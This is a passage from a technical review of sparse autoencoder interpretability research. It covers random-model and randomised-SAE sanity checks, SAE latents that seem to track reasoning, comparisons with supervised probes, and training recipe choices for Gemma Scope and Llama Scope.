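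Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate trained models from random ones. For each latent, they computed the entropy of its activation over different tokens, which is zero if the latent fires on a single token and 3 bits if its activation is spread evenly over eight. Entropy stayed low in the random models but rose from layer to layer in the trained ones, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things.

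This is a flaw in the metric, and it also weakens the argument for removing dense latents from Gemma Scope 2, which was based partly on their lower interpretability scores.

The result does not extend to every kind of model. Earlier work found that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues, who cite this work, suggest that language differs because its words and concepts are already sparse before any model processes them.

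### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised the SAE. They used neither Gemma Scope nor Llama Scope, but trained their own SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. Each SAE had 32 latents per activation dimension and trained on 500 million tokens. There were three handicapped versions:

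- In the **frozen decoder** version, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- In the **frozen encoder** version, the encoder directions stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
- In the **soft-frozen decoder** version, each decoder direction may move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.

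For BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the averages over three seeds were:

| | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Causal editing is the RAVEL test from *SAEBench*, for example moving Paris to Japan without changing the language that Parisians speak.

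No single random baseline matches the fully trained SAE on every metric, although Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match it. They cite a probing score of 0.69 for the frozen decoder, against 0.72 for the trained SAE, and a causal editing score of 0.73 for the soft-frozen decoder, against 0.72. Over all layers and models, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With three seeds per setting, a comparison that isn't significant doesn't show that the two are equal.

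The baselines are also less random than they sound. A decoder direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start $\mathbf{r}$ can be written as

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u},$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction of length 1 perpendicular to $\mathbf{r}$. Training is free to choose $\mathbf{u}$, so a soft-frozen latent can have a cosine of about 0.6 with whatever feature it needs. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature. Korznikov and colleagues prove that a soft-frozen latent will almost certainly never come within the 0.8 limit of a given feature, which is correct, but 0.6 is still far from chance. Tightening the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of about 0.31, lowered probing only from 0.659 to 0.637 and causal editing from 0.728 to 0.681.

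Probing and automated interpretability scores depend only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a trained encoder and a frozen random decoder can therefore score well on both, whether or not decoder directions matter. The frozen encoder is the stricter test for these scores, and it shows a clearer gap from the trained SAE. Its probing accuracy was 0.638, about 60% of the way from chance (0.5) to the trained SAE's accuracy. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained SAE's average score was 0.90.

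Even so, the scores are less sensitive than most people had assumed. Among 73,728 random latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. At layer 19, BatchTopK's causal editing scores were all between 0.49 and 0.52, whether or not parts of the SAE were random, so the test is of little use for ranking SAEs at that layer.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a synthetic test with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, 20 of them active on average. When some features were much more common than others, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. TopK, Llama Scope's rule, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. This advantage did not appear on real activations, where the handicapped TopK SAEs came as close to the trained one as those of the other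 types did. Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to the artificial setting.

They blame the evaluation methods and say they aren't judging SAEs themselves. The training recipe may also contribute. In one JumpReLU run, decoder directions were still close to their random starting points after a tenth of the training, although reconstruction had nearly stopped improving. Gemma Scope trained on at least eight times as many tokens, so its decoders had more time to move. Directions that stay near a random start would also help explain why SAEs trained from different seeds learn different dictionaries.

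### Features that seemed to track reasoning

Several groups have used SAEs to look for latents that represent reasoning. They usually compare text in which a model works through a problem step by step with ordinary text, and pick the latents whose activations differ most. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested what such latents respond to. They used 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset across several model families, so their findings aren't limited to one suite.

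They took the 100 latents with the largest difference in each combination and found the tokens that activated each most strongly, such as "wait" or "but". Inserting a few of those tokens into text without reasoning activated 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination. For the rest, a language model tried to write ordinary text that would activate the latent, and to paraphrase real reasoning so that the latent stayed off. It succeeded often enough that no latent met their definition of a reasoning feature, which must activate on reasoning however it is worded.

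They offer a mathematical reason why sparsity would lead to this. Suppose activations on reasoning text have two parts. One is a fixed direction for a cue such as the word "wait", with strength 1. The other has the same average squared length but is spread at random over 100 directions, because people and models can express the same reasoning in many ways, so each direction has a typical strength of 0.1. Even with a perfect dictionary, an SAE with an L1 penalty of $\lambda = 0.4$ sets anything below 0.2 to zero and shrinks everything else by 0.2. The cue keeps 64% of its squared length, while the spread-out part keeps about 1%.

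This implies that the problem comes from sparse decomposition itself, although the amount of sparsity matters. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the spread-out part would keep about 42%. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK.

The experiments can't separate this explanation from a simpler one. Choosing latents by the difference between two kinds of text finds whatever differs most, and step-by-step reasoning has distinctive words. The same procedure might well select word detectors from a dictionary that also contained a true reasoning feature ranked lower. The classification is also fairly severe, because it uses a latent's maximum activation over the text, so one inserted word can be enough, and it counts the strongest effect among several ways of inserting words. The results are a good reason to distrust a label that nobody has tried to disprove, but they don't show that SAEs lack reasoning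 features.

### What SAEs offer that the baselines don't

Difference in means and linear probes need someone to name the concept first and collect examples of it. An SAE learns its directions without labels, so a researcher can find concepts she wasn't looking for. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this difference but add that supervised methods can add a new concept later without retraining the whole dictionary.

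In the benchmark studies, SAE latents helped reveal problems in the datasets. While preparing the harmful-intent data, Smith and colleagues found with SAE latents that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. They corrected this before comparing methods, which also helped the linear probes. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a punctuation latent could be used to distinguish human from AI-written text in one dataset, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. Another latent fired on ungrammatical sentences that were labeled correct in a standard dataset.

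In both cases from Kantamneni and colleagues, a plain logistic regression could find the same problem. But they built those checks after finding the problems with the SAE, when they already knew what to look for. They grant that SAEs have a practical advantage because many latents already have labels, and that an SAE can list many separate properties while a single classifier gives one direction. Smith and colleagues think they could have found their formatting problem without SAEs, given more time. This suggests that SAEs save time on exploration, a benefit none of the benchmarks measured.

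For the grammar example, Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on the correct labels. The single latent was more accurate than the logistic regression on sentences that the dataset had mislabelled, probably because a probe with one input has little capacity to learn wrong labels. The two were about equally accurate across all sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

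Circuit tracing is the other main use that these benchmarks leave out. A steering direction or a probe describes only one place in the model, so neither can follow a computation from layer to layer. Marks and co-authors (2024) used circuits of SAE features to find and remove bias in a classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues list this study among the few cases in which SAEs helped with a real task, but note that each of these studies examines a single example and that the baselines vary in strength. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test transcoders or crosscoders, so it is unknown whether random versions of them would produce equally convincing circuits.

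### Would a better recipe change the results?

Changing the SAE had mixed results. Training it on chat data closed half the gap with the baseline in detecting harmful requests. A higher L0 improved probing but not steering, and width and activation rule made little difference to probing. Only the choice of latents and labels, which is made after training, substantially changed a steering result.

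Both suites divide activations by a single number, so the directions in which the model's activations vary most also count most in the squared error. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied a related choice on synthetic data with known features. They trained the same kind of SAE on the same information in coordinates that weighted the directions differently. In one experiment, removing the unequal weights raised the similarity between learned and true features from 0.506 to 0.913. When they generated the features in the weighted coordinates instead, removing the weights made recovery worse. Nobody knows which coordinates are right for a real language model, and no benchmark of Gemma Scope or Llama Scope has varied them.

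AxBench and the two probing studies all predate Gemma Scope 2, and Jørgensen and Hansen also used the original suite. The changes in the newer recipe address several of the suspected causes at once. Both Wu and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues have published their code, so rerunning their comparisons on Gemma 3 would take fairly little work and would help show whether those changes improve anything beyond the metrics they were designed to improve.
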